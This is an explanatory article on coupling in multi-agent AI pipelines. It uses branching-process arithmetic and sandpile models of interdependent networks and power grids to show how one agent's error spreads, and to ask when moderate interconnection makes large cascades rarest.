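# How Tightly to Couple AI Agents in Multi-Agent Pipelines

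## What does it mean to couple AI agents tightly or loosely?

A multi-agent pipeline is a group of AI agents that divide a task and pass work to one another. Coupling is how strongly one agent's output affects the others. Strong coupling lets agents share findings and correct each other, but it also gives mistakes more ways to spread, so one agent's early error can end up in everything the group produces. Engineers of power grids have long faced a similar trade-off, and at least one mathematical model of failure suggests that the largest failures are rarest when there is a moderate amount of interconnection. Whether the same is true of AI agents depends partly on the definition of coupling, and people use the word in at least four ways.

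### Agents, pipelines and links

An agent is a large language model that carries out a task in steps, usually with tools such as web search. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes agents, which choose their own next step, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the path in advance. Pipelines often combine the two by running an agent inside each stage of a fixed sequence.

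Suppose a company sets up six agents to produce a report on the heat pump market. A planner draws up the questions, two researchers look for answers, a writer drafts the text, a checker reviews the draft, and an editor prepares the final version. The first researcher misreads a table and notes that sales grew by 40%, when the table gives 4%. The writer builds a chapter around the sales boom. The checker sees only the draft and the notes, finds that they agree, and passes both. The editor puts the boom in the headline. Every agent except the first researcher did a reasonable job with the material it had. A chain of errors like this, set off by one initial error, is called a cascade.

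The error travelled over links, where a link is any channel by which one agent's output enters another agent's input. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give links a direction. The researcher has a link to the writer if the researcher's output forms part of the text that the writer's model reads before generating its own. Reid and colleagues also count a shared file system as a channel, so two agents that read and edit the same document can have a link that nobody designed.

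Teams like this one are less common than readers might expect from the amount of research on them. Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with companies in mid-2026 that organisations have many agents but rarely connect them on purpose. The main exception is coding tools, where one agent starts several workers and gives each a sub-task. Some customer-service systems also pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist, usually in a single hand-off with the full context attached.

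### Four kinds of coupling

The terms "loose coupling" and "tight coupling" are older than AI agents. The organisational theorist Karl Weick helped popularise them with a 1976 paper on schools. Weick (1988) later explained in *Loose Coupling* that the paper grew out of a complaint that systems theorists treated interdependence as a constant when it was a variable. He also came to think that organisations are loose and tight at once, because their parts connect on several dimensions and can be close on one and distant on another, as they can in the heat-pump team.

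The most visible dimension of coupling is the number of links between agents. If the editor can read the researchers' notes as well as the draft, the team has two more links.

Links also differ in how much they carry. The researcher could send the writer a full set of notes with the original table, a one-line summary, or a form with fixed fields. Sending less doesn't necessarily make the link safer, because a one-line summary can pass on a mistaken claim like "Sales grew by 40%" without the table that would expose the mistake.

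A third dimension is the number of rounds. The writer and the checker might exchange drafts once or ten times. Each round gives the checker another chance to catch an error, but also to start accepting it.

The last aspect is dependence, meaning how far a step has to rely on the steps before it. The two researchers can work side by side, but the writer can't start without their notes. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote about industrial accidents in the 1980s, had a similar idea of tight coupling. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US patient-safety site, he meant that once a process has started, it must finish within a certain period. A pipeline with a deadline and no way to pause is tight in this sense even if it has few links. A designer can loosen it without removing any links, for instance by having the checker open the original table instead of relying on the notes.

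These dimensions do not move together. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared several team designs on the same tasks and recorded the coordination overhead of each relative to a single agent. The overhead was 263% when every agent could talk to every other, and 285% when all communication ran through one coordinator, even though that design had far fewer links.

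Similarity is better treated separately from coupling, although some authors combine them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "strong coupling" as a risk and uses the term for agents that are too close and too similar. If both researchers run on the same model, both may misread the same table in the same way without communicating, and cutting links between them would not prevent this. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

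### Chain, star and mesh

The pattern of links is the team's topology. Three patterns come up again and again.

In a chain, each of the six agents passes its work to the next, from planner to first researcher, second researcher, writer, checker and editor. In a star, one agent, say the planner, exchanges messages with each of the other five, which don't message each other. In a mesh, every agent is linked to every other. Many real systems fall between these. One common compromise is to group the agents into modules, with many links inside each module and few to the outside. The planner and the researchers could form one module and the writer, checker and editor another, with a single link between the planner and the writer.

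Degree and density help to compare how agents are linked. An agent's degree is the number of links it has. Density is the share of all possible links that are present. For example, six agents have 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 possible links.

| Pattern | Links | Density | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | 33% | 1 at each end, 2 in between |
| Star | 5 | 33% | 5 for the hub, 1 for the others |
| Two modules of three | 7 | 47% | 3 for the two agents that join the modules, 2 for the others |
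| Mesh | 15 | 100% | 5 for every agent |

The count treats each link as one connection, whether messages run one way or both. If they run both ways, the mesh has 30 one-way channels. The gap between the chain and the mesh widens quickly with size. With 100 agents, a chain has 99 links and a mesh has 4,950.

The chain and the star have the same density but behave quite differently. In the chain, the planner's mistake has to pass through four other agents before it reaches the editor, and any of them might stop it. In the star, no agent is more than two steps from any other, and everything passes through the hub, so the hub can protect or ruin the whole team's work depending on how good it is. Even the full drawing doesn't show what each agent does with the work it receives. In one design that Kim and colleagues tested, the agents all send their work to a central collector, which looks like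 a star on paper, but the collector only pastes the pieces together without comparing them. Experiments on how far errors travel in each pattern have to control for such differences.

### How errors add up in a chain

Even when mistakes don't spread from one step to the next, long chains often produce them. Suppose the heat-pump report takes 50 steps and each step comes out right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so about four reports in ten would contain at least one mistake.

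The result is very sensitive to the accuracy of each step. At 99.9% per step, all 50 steps succeed about 95% of the time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of a perfect run falls to one half. That length is ln(0.5) / ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step, which comes to about 69 steps at 99% and about 693 at 99.9%.

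Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that nothing corrects an error. Real models break both assumptions. In their experiments, models had to keep a running sum of numbers from a list, with the plan and all the facts supplied. Accuracy per step fell as the run went on, partly because models became more likely to err when their context contained their own earlier errors. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models that reasoned at length before answering. A working checker improves the final result by stopping some errors from reaching the end.

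Errors are also independent under the simple formula. A 50-step run has no errors 60% of the time, exactly one 31% of the time, and two or more only 9% of the time. Runs with many errors are extremely rare unless one error causes others.

### The branching number

The branching number is the average number of new errors that one error directly causes. Researchers who study blackouts use the same quantity. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) defines it as the average number of "child" outages for each "parent" outage.

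A first estimate of how far an error spreads among agents is the number of agents that receive the faulty output times the adoption rate, which is the chance that an agent exposed to a false claim accepts it and builds on it. Xie and colleagues count a claim as adopted if the agent's output implies the claim or would collapse without it, so a checker that quotes the 40% to reject it has not adopted it. Epidemiologists estimate the spread of a disease in much the same way. *Cellular Superspreaders*, an article on HIV, multiplies the number of people an infected person meets by the chance of infecting each one.

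Suppose the researcher's notes go to three agents and the adoption rate is 20%. The branching number is then 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, so one error leads on average to 0.6 further errors, those lead to 0.36, and so on. Including the first error, the average total is 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 errors. As long as the branching number stays below one, each generation is on average smaller than the last and the cascade dies out. But the cascade can still be large when the number is close to one, with an average total of 10 errors at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99.

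If the notes go to five agents and the adoption rate is 30%, the branching number is 1.5. Each generation is then larger on average than the last, and the cascade can keep growing until it runs out of agents. But if the number of new errors varies randomly around 1.5 (following a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events), about 42% of cascades still die out early. In a team of six, growth also stops soon because few agents are left to mislead.

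Errors can spread little on average even when one agent's errors spread much more than the others'. In the earlier star, with messages running both ways and the adoption rate still at 30%, an error by the hub directly causes 1.5 new errors on average, and an error by any other agent causes 0.3. The average over the six agents is 0.5, which sounds safe. The chain has the same average, but no agent's error causes more than 0.6. The hub is like a "superspreader" in an epidemic. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that when people differ a lot in how many others they infect, large outbreaks can happen even with an average below one.

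Doubling the links doubles the branching number only if the adoption rate stays the same, and much of the disagreement over coupling is about whether it does. An extra link might bring the writer a correct figure for sales growth, and the writer might then reject the wrong one it already had. The link might equally bring a second copy of the wrong figure, which would look like confirmation.

### Average error and the risk of a large cascade

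Two designs can average the same number of errors but carry very different risks. Imagine two teams of 100 agents that both average one wrong agent per run. In the first team, exactly one agent is wrong in every run. In the second, all the agents are right in 99% of runs, and all 100 are wrong in the remaining 1%.

Which design is better depends on how much harm a single error does. If the team takes a majority vote, the first design never fails, while the second fails once in 100 runs, with a unanimous wrong answer. If one bad component is enough to spoil the product, the first design fails every time and the second is far better. Average error isn't enough to choose between them. The choice also requires setting a threshold, such as half the agents being wrong, and measuring how often a run crosses it. This frequency is the tail risk, which is what people usually fear when they worry about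 cascades.

The second design is easy to build by accident. A developer only has to give all 100 agents one brief that is wrong 1% of the time, or one model with a blind spot. Adding agents does not help, because shared errors do not average out as the group grows. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) makes this point about AI agents in financial markets. Testing may also miss the problem, since a developer who tries the second design 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing it fail.

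Some evidence suggests that agents' behaviour is lopsided in this way. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) found that chains of delegation and contradiction among language-model agents are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones occur far more often than a bell curve would predict. These chains covered activity in general, and many presumably did no harm. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes runs on long tasks as either going fine or derailing badly, with no reliable way yet to predict which.

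### Four possible answers

The relevant plot is therefore the chance of a large cascade against the level of coupling. The curve could take any of four basic shapes.

- It could rise throughout. Every link is one more route for an error, and if agents mostly accept what they receive, the safest team is the one that talks least.
- It could fall throughout. Links also carry corrections, and in physical systems they let neighbours share a burden that would break one of them alone.
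- It could be lowest in the middle. This is the result of *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), in which a few connections between two networks make the largest avalanches in one of them rarer and many connections bring them back.
- It could be highest in the middle. A sparse network may be too broken up for anything to travel far, while in a dense one each agent hears from so many others that a single wrong voice carries little weight.

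The curve relating risk to tightness may differ among the four kinds of coupling. If risk rises with dependence but falls with the number of rounds, for example, no single level of tightness would be best, even for one team. The curve's shape could also change with the threshold, since a link that spreads small errors more widely may also make the largest ones less likely.

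## Why can a few links between two sandpiles make the largest avalanches rarer?

The suggestion that large cascades might be rarest when connection is moderate comes from a model of sandpiles. In 1987 the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described a grid on which grains pile up and spill over, and other researchers have since applied the model to blackouts, earthquakes, forest fires and banks. The model tracks only a load, such as electric power, which moves to a node's neighbours when the node can't hold any more. Unlike AI agents, the nodes don't send messages or make mistakes. But the model is simple enough to follow by hand, so it's fairly easy to see where an optimum could come from.

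### The rules of the sandpile

In one classic version, every square of a grid has four neighbours. A square that collects four grains sheds one to each neighbour, and grains that fall off the edge of the grid are gone. The network version works with any pattern of links. Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *A Bottom-Up Model of Self-Organized Criticality on Networks*, use these rules:

1. Drop one grain on a random node.
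2. A node with k links can hold at most k − 1 grains. If a new grain takes it to k, the node topples, which means that it sends one grain along each of its links.
3. Each grain on the move has a small chance, f, of vanishing before it arrives.
4. Any neighbour that now has more than it can hold topples in the same way. The avalanche ends when no node is over its capacity, and then the next grain falls.

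The size of an avalanche is the number of topplings. Many grains cause none because they land on a node that can hold another.

A small example has six nodes in two triangles, A–B–C and D–E–F, joined by the links A–D, B–E and C–F. Every node has three links and can hold two grains. Suppose no grains vanish and a grain lands on A, which is already full.

| Event | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
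| Start | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Grain lands on A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A topples | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B topples | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| E topples | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| D topples | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The avalanche has size four. Nothing would have happened if the same grain had landed on C. If the grain from B to E had vanished, the avalanche would have stopped after two topplings. D had room for one more grain at the start, but it toppled because A and E each sent it one.

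Losing grains keeps the network from filling up. These six nodes can hold 12 grains in total, so without any loss, the thirteenth grain at the latest would start an avalanche that never ended.

### One toppling causes one more

In a sandpile, the branching number is the average number of new topplings that each toppling causes, and it is close to one for almost any pattern of links. Goh, Lee and colleagues derived this in *Sandpile on scale-free networks* by assuming that a node at rest is equally likely to hold any number of grains from 0 to k − 1, where k is its number of links. The node is then full with chance 1/k, so an arriving grain topples it with chance 1/k. When it topples, it sheds k grains. It therefore sends out an average of one grain for each grain that arrives, whether it has three links or ten.

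The same cancellation works for a network with a mixture of nodes. Let P(k) be the share of nodes with k links and K the average number of links per node. A travelling grain reaches a node with k links with chance kP(k)/K, because nodes with more links sit at the end of more of the possible routes. The average number of grains that one grain sets moving is therefore

Σ [kP(k)/K] × (1/k) × k = Σ kP(k)/K = 1.

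The sandpile also returns to this value if it moves away. Noël and colleagues explain that when the branching number is below one, avalanches stay small and few grains vanish, so sand builds up and more nodes become full. When it is above one, huge avalanches remove more sand than arrives. In *Self-Organized Branching Processes*, a mathematical treatment of the same mechanism, a very large system also settles at a branching number of one.

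This balance also determines the average size of an avalanche. If f is 0.01 and every node has three links, each toppling loses 0.03 grains on average. In the long run one grain must leave for every grain that arrives, so each grain dropped must cause 1/0.03, or about 33, topplings on average. The branching argument gives the same answer. Fiagbe, de Kemmeter and Carletti (2026) calculated in *Sandpile Models on complex networks* that loss lowers the branching number to 1 − f, here 0.99. Avalanches then average 100 topplings, and one dropped grain in three starts one, which is about 33 topplings per grain.

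The assumption behind the 1/k rule is wrong for a sandpile at rest. Noël and colleagues simulated ten million nodes with three links each and found that 58% were full, not the 33% the rule predicts. If each of a toppling node's three grains had a 58% chance of landing on a full node, the branching number would be about 1.7 and avalanches would keep growing. One reason they don't is that one of the three grains goes straight back to the node that set off the toppling, which has just emptied. The other two go to neighbours that are full about 53% of the time, because a full node is slightly less likely than average to have full neighbours. Two grains at that rate give a branching number of about 1.07.

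Turalska, Burghardt and colleagues (2019) added to the explanation in *Cascading failures in scale-free interdependent networks* by tracking the sand on each node as an avalanche reached it. The first few nodes in a large avalanche were far from following the 1/k rule, but the later nodes, which make up most of the avalanche, came close. The rule is therefore a reasonable guide to large avalanches.

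The argument also assumes that the branches of an avalanche never meet, but in the six-node example they met at D. Short loops are rare in large random networks with few links per node. Where such loops are common, large avalanches happen more often than the argument predicts, as Fiagbe and colleagues found when they simulated networks with many triangles.

### What an exponent of 3/2 means

When the branching number is exactly one, the chance of an avalanche of size s is proportional to s^(−3/2) for large s, which is a power law with exponent 3/2. Goh and colleagues measured an exponent of 1.52 in simulated random networks of a million nodes. The exponent is the same for most patterns of links, but it rises towards 2 if a few nodes have an enormous number of links.

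Large avalanches are rare under this law, but the chance of one with at least s topplings falls only as 1/√s. Each hundredfold increase in size makes avalanches ten times rarer, so those of at least 1,000 topplings are ten times rarer than those of at least 10. Avalanches have no typical size, and a long run of small ones is a poor guide to how big the next could be.

A slightly lower branching number makes very large avalanches much rarer. *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard approximation, in which avalanche sizes follow a power law up to roughly 1/(1 − b)² topplings, where b is the branching number, and larger avalanches become exponentially rarer. At b = 0.99 this limit is about 10,000 topplings, so the largest avalanches can run through a whole network of a few thousand nodes. At b = 0.97 the limit is about 1,100.

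### Two networks with links between them

Charles Brummitt, Raissa D'Souza and E. A. Leicht connected two sandpiles in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*. Their networks, a and b, have 2,000 nodes each. Every node has three links to random nodes in its own network and, with probability p (the interconnectivity), one link to a node in the other. There are about two links between the networks at p = 0.001 and about 150 at p = 0.075, which is still few compared with the 3,000 links within each network. A node with a link to the other network has four links, so it can hold three grains instead of two.

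The three researchers dropped two million grains at random over both networks, with f set at 0.01 so that the largest avalanches would topple almost everything. They counted an avalanche as large if it caused more than 1,000 topplings in network a, which is half its number of nodes. (Nodes can topple more than once, so such an avalanche may involve somewhat fewer than 1,000 of them.)

As p rose from 0.001 to about 0.075, large avalanches in network a became 70% rarer, and those that started in a became 80% rarer. Large avalanches were rarest at an estimated p of 0.075 ± 0.01 and became more frequent again above it.

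Large avalanches in a fell less overall than those that started in a, because large avalanches arriving from b kept becoming more common as p rose. The two percentages imply that, at the minimum, at least a third of the remaining large avalanches in a had started in b. Beyond the best value of p, raising p further adds more large avalanches from b than it prevents from starting in a.

The links between the networks hardly change the average number of topplings per dropped grain. At p = 0.075 a node has 3.075 links on average, so each dropped grain must cause about 1 / (3.075 × 0.01) = 32.5 topplings across both networks, compared with 33.3 without the links between them. Half of these occur in network a in either case. Its average therefore falls by only about 2%, while its large avalanches become 70% rarer, so the topplings missing from large avalanches must occur in smaller ones.

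### Why the first links help

The averages in the two-network model follow from the 1/k rule. A node in a that topples sends three grains to neighbours in a. A share 1 − p of these neighbours have three links and topple with chance 1/3. The other share, p, have a fourth link to b and topple with chance 1/4. The average number of new topplings in a is

3 × [(1 − p)/3 + p/4] = 1 − p/4.

With chance p, the node also sends a grain to b. The node that receives it also has four links, so it topples with chance 1/4, and the average number of new topplings in b is p/4. For networks with z internal links per node, the average number of new topplings is 1 − p/(1 + z) in a and p/(1 + z) in b.

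| p | Links between the networks | New topplings in the same network | New topplings in the other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.99975 | 0.00025 |
| 0.075 | 150 | 0.981 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At p = 0.075, 1,000 topplings in network a lead on average to 981 more in a and 19 in network b. This is because a node with an outside link needs four grains to topple but returns only three to its own network. The fourth goes to b, where three times out of four it lands on a node with room and stays there. If it starts an avalanche in b, that avalanche will probably be small and die out before it sends any grains back. In an earlier study of the same kind of model, *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2010) described the neighbouring network as a reservoir for extra load.

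A leak of about 2% per step compounds as an avalanche continues. Goh and colleagues found that the size of an avalanche grows roughly as the square of the number of steps it lasts, so an avalanche of 10 topplings takes about three steps and one of 1,000 takes about 32. If nothing came back from b, the leak would reduce the average activity in a by about 6% after three steps and by 45% after 32. The links therefore stop many of the long avalanches but hardly affect small ones while they are under way.

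A rough estimate, not in the paper, suggests that this leak is about large enough to explain the whole drop. Together with the 1% loss of grains, the leak lowers the branching number within sandpile a from 0.99 to about 0.971. The limit on the power law then falls from around 10,000 topplings to around 1,200, close to the 1,000-toppling threshold for a large avalanche. The chance of an avalanche above that threshold falls by 70% to 80% from its value at p = 0.001, depending on the constant in the formula for the limit. In the simulations, the fall was 80% for avalanches that start in a.

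The same estimate fails at high p. At p = 0.5 it puts the limit at about 56 topplings, so large avalanches should almost disappear. In the simulations they become more common, because a lot of sand is now coming back from the other pile.

### Why more links make things worse

The two averages in each row of the table add up to one. Links move topplings from one network to the other without removing any. An avalanche in the pair as a whole is as likely to keep going at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.001, apart from the usual loss of grains.

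Avalanches cross between the sandpiles more often as p increases. An avalanche of 1,000 topplings in sandpile a directly causes an average of 0.25 topplings in sandpile b at p = 0.001, about 19 at p = 0.075, and 125 at p = 0.5. Each toppling it causes in b can start a new avalanche there, which can cross back into a. Avalanches that begin in b reach a in the same way.

With enough links, the two networks start to behave like a single network of 4,000 nodes. Network a then has a large avalanche whenever the combined network has about 2,000 topplings. Under the 3/2 law, this is less likely than 1,000 topplings by a factor of √2. But a grain that lands in either network can now set off such an avalanche, which doubles the number of chances. If no sand vanished, network a would have large avalanches about 2/√2, or 1.4, times as often as on its own. Losing sand reduces this factor by cutting the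 largest avalanches short, but the protection that the first few links gave is still gone.

The second reason is that new links add capacity. Each one lets the nodes at both ends hold one more grain, and over time the extra space fills with sand that can add to an avalanche. If all amounts are equally likely, a node with three links holds one grain on average and a node with four holds one and a half. The new links therefore increase the sand in the network by less than 4% at p = 0.075 and by 50% at p = 1. Extra load is probably a minor factor near the minimum and a larger one at much higher p. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht give both reasons for the rise in network a, but they don't measure how much each contributes.

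This part of the model depends on the rule that each added link raises capacity. The rule makes some sense for a power grid, where a new line often brings new capacity and new demand. The researchers also found a weak correlation in real grid data between a node's number of links and the power that flows through it. If new links brought no extra load, a system would lack the second reason for the rise, though it could still have the first.

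### How much of the result is theory?

Given the 1/k rule, the branching number of one, the two averages, and the pair of networks' combined branching number of one at every p are all derived. The 70% and 80% reductions and the position of the minimum come entirely from simulation.

The usual way to calculate the chance of large avalanches in one network is to combine the probabilities of all sizes into a single function, called a generating function. An avalanche consists of one toppling plus the avalanches it sets off, which gives an equation for the function. The function stops being smooth at a point called its singularity, and its behaviour near that point determines how quickly the probabilities fall for very large sizes. This calculation gives the exponent of 3/2.

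Two networks need two such functions, each of which depends on the number of topplings in a and the number in b. The three researchers found no usable singularities at finite values. Another technique for functions of this kind requires an explicit formula, which the equations for the two networks don't give.

A computer can calculate the exact probabilities one by one, but this doesn't reach large enough avalanches either. The researchers estimated that a typical laptop would take about a week to go up to 20 topplings in each network. They considered the method practical for avalanches of fewer than 50 topplings, but the interesting ones have more than 1,000. Average sizes don't help, because without loss they are all infinite, and the ratios between them don't depend on p. The paper therefore explains the minimum but has no formula for where it occurs.

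The simulations support the general shape of the curve. The minimum stayed near p = 0.075 when the researchers moved the threshold for a large avalanche between 400 and 1,500 topplings. They also found a minimum when they changed the size of the networks or the number of internal links, and when they let that number vary moderately from node to node, although the best value of p moved.

| Nodes per network | Internal links per node | Best p | Links between the networks at that p |
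|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 | 0.075 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.12 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.2 | 200 |

With four internal links, each node has more capacity to withstand avalanches from outside, so the network can tolerate more connections. The researchers expect the best p to stay above zero even in an infinitely large network, because it seems to depend on the ratio of links between the networks to links within them. But at the best p, this ratio was 8% for the smaller pair with three internal links per node and 5% for the larger pair. Two sizes aren't enough to tell whether the ratio levels off or keeps falling as the networks grow.

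Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht also tried adding links inside a single network of 1,000 nodes. As before, each node started with three links and gained a fourth with probability p. The chance of an avalanche of more than 500 topplings hardly changed. The minimum therefore depends on having separate groups with few links between them, and a designer couldn't produce it by changing how densely one network is linked.

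## Whose cascades does the sandpile optimum reduce, and under what conditions?

The minimum near p = 0.075 applies to avalanches of more than about 400 topplings in one of the two networks. For smaller avalanches, or for both networks taken together, the best number of links is different and often zero.

### Small, medium and large avalanches

For *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht also counted the avalanches in network a in narrow bands of size.

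| Topplings in network a | How their frequency changes as p rises | Best p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 51 | Rises throughout | 0 |
| 100 to 150 | Rises to a peak near p = 0.05, then falls | 0 or 1 |
| Bands of 50 between 400 and 1,500 | Falls to a low near p = 0.075, then rises | 0.075 |

The peak turns into a dip at about 350 topplings.

A few links stop some avalanches that would have passed 1,000 topplings, and some of these end at 100 to 150 instead. With many links, the leak into b is probably strong enough to stop avalanches before they reach that size, which would explain why the number in the middle band falls again.

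The three researchers compare this with forest fires. Putting out every small fire lets fuel build up for a large one, and some models of blackouts suggest that upgrades that prevent small outages have a similar effect. An owner who wants as few incidents as possible should keep the network isolated, while one who fears only a collapse should build some links. If a single error can spoil the product of a team of agents, the team also needs as few incidents as possible, so the optimum would be no use to it.

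### The two networks as one system

If topplings in networks a and b count equally, the minimum disappears and the largest avalanches keep growing with p. In a pair of 1,000-node networks, the researchers ranked avalanches by total size at p = 0.005 and p = 0.1. Avalanches at p = 0.1 were on average 205 topplings larger than those of the same rank at p = 0.005.

This growth could come from extra capacity, since the new links let the two networks hold about 190 more grains, or from the extra routes between the networks. To separate these explanations, the researchers ran a control in which a node gained an outside link only by giving up an inside one, so every node kept three links and room for two grains. The same rise in p then added only 1.4 topplings at a given rank, well within the noise. Almost all of the growth therefore came from the added capacity.

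However, the control used a loss rate of 5%, at which the power law ends at around 400 topplings, so few avalanches can have been large enough to fill one network and spill into the other. At a lower loss rate, the links themselves might matter more.

Rewiring might also keep the benefit for each individual network. Under the 1/k rule, each toppling in a causes p/3 topplings in b after rewiring, compared with p/4 when the links are extra, so the leak that protects a is slightly stronger. The control measured only total sizes, so it didn't test this. The researchers treated extra links as the main case because grid owners usually build new lines without removing old ones, but a designer of agent pipelines can easily swap one link for another.

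### Avalanches that are large in both networks

In their 2010 study, Brummitt and colleagues calculated how often an avalanche is large in both of two connected networks. These avalanches were more frequent than in a pair of unconnected networks with independent avalanches, because a large avalanche in one connected network is likely to spread to the other, and the avalanches in the two networks can then amplify each other. Every node in the calculation had one link to the other network, plus three internal links in one network and ten in the other, so these networks had far more links between them than the pair at p = 0.075.

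This result is compatible with the rewiring control because links can spread an avalanche over both networks without changing its total size. For example, there could be 1,000 topplings in each network instead of 2,000 in one.

Anyone responsible for both networks therefore has to decide what counts as a disaster. The chance of a large avalanche in either network is at most the sum of the two networks' chances, so it falls by about 70% at p = 0.075, as each network's own risk does. But links between the networks make a large avalanche in both at once, or a very large total across the two, more likely. The designer of a whole agent pipeline has to make the same decision about its modules.

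Brummitt and colleagues liken the owners' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off. The comparison is inexact because adding a few links does lower the risk to an owner's own network. The links instead hurt people who depend on both networks and need one to work when the other fails.

### Links inside a group do not help

The benefit also depends on where the links go. Extra links inside one network hardly change its chance of a large avalanche, because they carry no sand out of it.

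Fiagbe and colleagues found the same insensitivity in random networks of 10,000 nodes, where the exponent stayed at 3/2 for every density of links they tried. Links that close triangles can raise the risk of large avalanches. In simulated networks with hubs, the exponent fell from 1.64 to 1.36 as the chance of closing a triangle rose from 0 to 1. With that drop, avalanches at least 100 times as large go from being about 19 times rarer to only about 5 times rarer. The effect of short loops varies, though. On a square grid and on a ring, which both have many short loops, avalanche sizes followed no clear power law.

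The most important condition for agents is that the sandpile optimum applies only to links between groups that are otherwise separate. In the heat-pump team with two modules of three agents, these are the link between the planner and the writer and any other links between the two modules.

### Unequal networks

When two networks differ in strength, the number of links between them that best limits cascades is different for each. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* joins a network with three internal links per node to one with four, whose nodes can hold more sand. The table compares the results with those for pairs of equally strong networks.

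| Internal links per node | Neighbour's internal links per node | Preferred p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.075 or 0.12, depending on network size |
| 4 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.3 |

The optimal number of links is lower for the weaker network because it receives larger avalanches than it sends. The researchers derived a ratio of (1 + 4)/(1 + 3) between the average sizes, so avalanches that cross from the stronger network cause, on average, 25% more topplings in the weaker one than avalanches crossing the other way cause in the stronger one.

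Every link joins both networks, so their owners share the same p and can't both have the level they prefer. Between p = 0.05 and p = 0.3, each added link protects the stronger network but increases the weaker network's risk. The weaker network's owner could respond by adding capacity, which the researchers warn could start an arms race.

In the extreme case, a network receives all its load from its neighbour. Brummitt and colleagues simulated this for the 2010 study by dropping sand only on network a. With 1,000 nodes in each network, only about ten links between them were enough for avalanches from a to overwhelm b, and in one setting about one avalanche in 20 toppled nearly all of b. These avalanches were larger and more frequent when b had fewer internal links than a. Without links to a, b would have had no sand and no avalanches, so p = 0 is best for b.

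### Two real grid maps

The researchers also ran the sandpile on maps of two neighbouring power grids in the southeastern United States, using data from the federal energy regulator. The grids have 439 and 504 nodes and eight connections between them. The researchers compared simulations with these eight connections, with none, and with 16.

The largest avalanches in the 504-node grid shrank as connections were added, while the largest across both grids grew by roughly the added capacity. Even 16 connections reach only about 3% of the nodes in the larger grid, well below the share at which the random networks reached their minimum. The researchers saw no principled way to add many more, because each node's location limits where a line could run. The results from the real grids therefore support the benefit of the first few connections but can't show whether there is a minimum.

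Load differs between the grids as well. The researchers dropped more and more sand on the smaller grid until the largest avalanches spreading from it into the larger grid matched the largest that started in the larger one. With 16 connections, this took about 15 times as much sand per node as the larger grid received, and with eight, it took more than 20 times as much. They put the smaller grid's actual load per node at about 0.7 times the larger grid's. The larger grid's owner should therefore want more connections than if the loads were equal, and the smaller grid's owner should want fewer, so these two owners can't both be satisfied either.

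### Networks with hubs

In the networks so far, every node had roughly the same number of links. Turalska and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of 5,000-node networks in which a few hubs had many more links than the rest. They counted an avalanche as large if it caused more than 2,500 topplings in one network. Within each network, nodes either tended to link to nodes with a similar number of links or linked to others regardless of how many links they had. Between the networks, they tested links between random nodes and links from hub to hub.

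| Links inside each network | Links between the networks | Chance of a large avalanche in one network as p rises |
|---|---|---|
| Regardless of degree | Random or hub to hub | Falls, then stays roughly level above about 0.3 |
| Mostly between nodes of similar degree | Hub to hub | Falls, then stays level above about 0.2 |
| Mostly between nodes of similar degree | Random | Falls, then rises clearly |

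Only the last design reproduces the clear rise at high p. In the others, once a network has enough links to get the benefit, adding more does little harm, so the exact number of links matters much less.

Turalska and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference between the two designs that link similar nodes to each other. A large avalanche in such a network needs several hubs to topple, which is rare. Random links to the other network connect hubs to small nodes, which topple more often and can push the hubs over their limit. Hub-to-hub links avoid this.

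Avalanches of more than 5,000 topplings across both networks still became more frequent as p increased in every design. Above p = 0.3, they were rarest when similar nodes linked to each other and hubs linked to hubs.

### Control and other kinds of coupling

An owner can also change how often avalanches start, without changing the links. Turalska and Swami (2020), in *Greedy control of cascading failures in interdependent networks*, gave each of two networks a setting for the chance that a new grain lands on a full node and starts an avalanche. Without control, this chance was 37% in one of their networks. Raising it causes many small avalanches that keep the load down, while lowering it makes avalanches rare but lets sand build up until an avalanche runs through the whole network.

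A network scored one point for each grain that caused no avalanche and lost points for each avalanche according to its size. When both networks used the same low setting, extra links improved the score by giving each network somewhere to shed its load. When both used the same high setting, extra links lowered the score because they mainly brought in more avalanches. This agrees with the results by size, where links help a network prone to rare collapses and harm one with frequent small failures.

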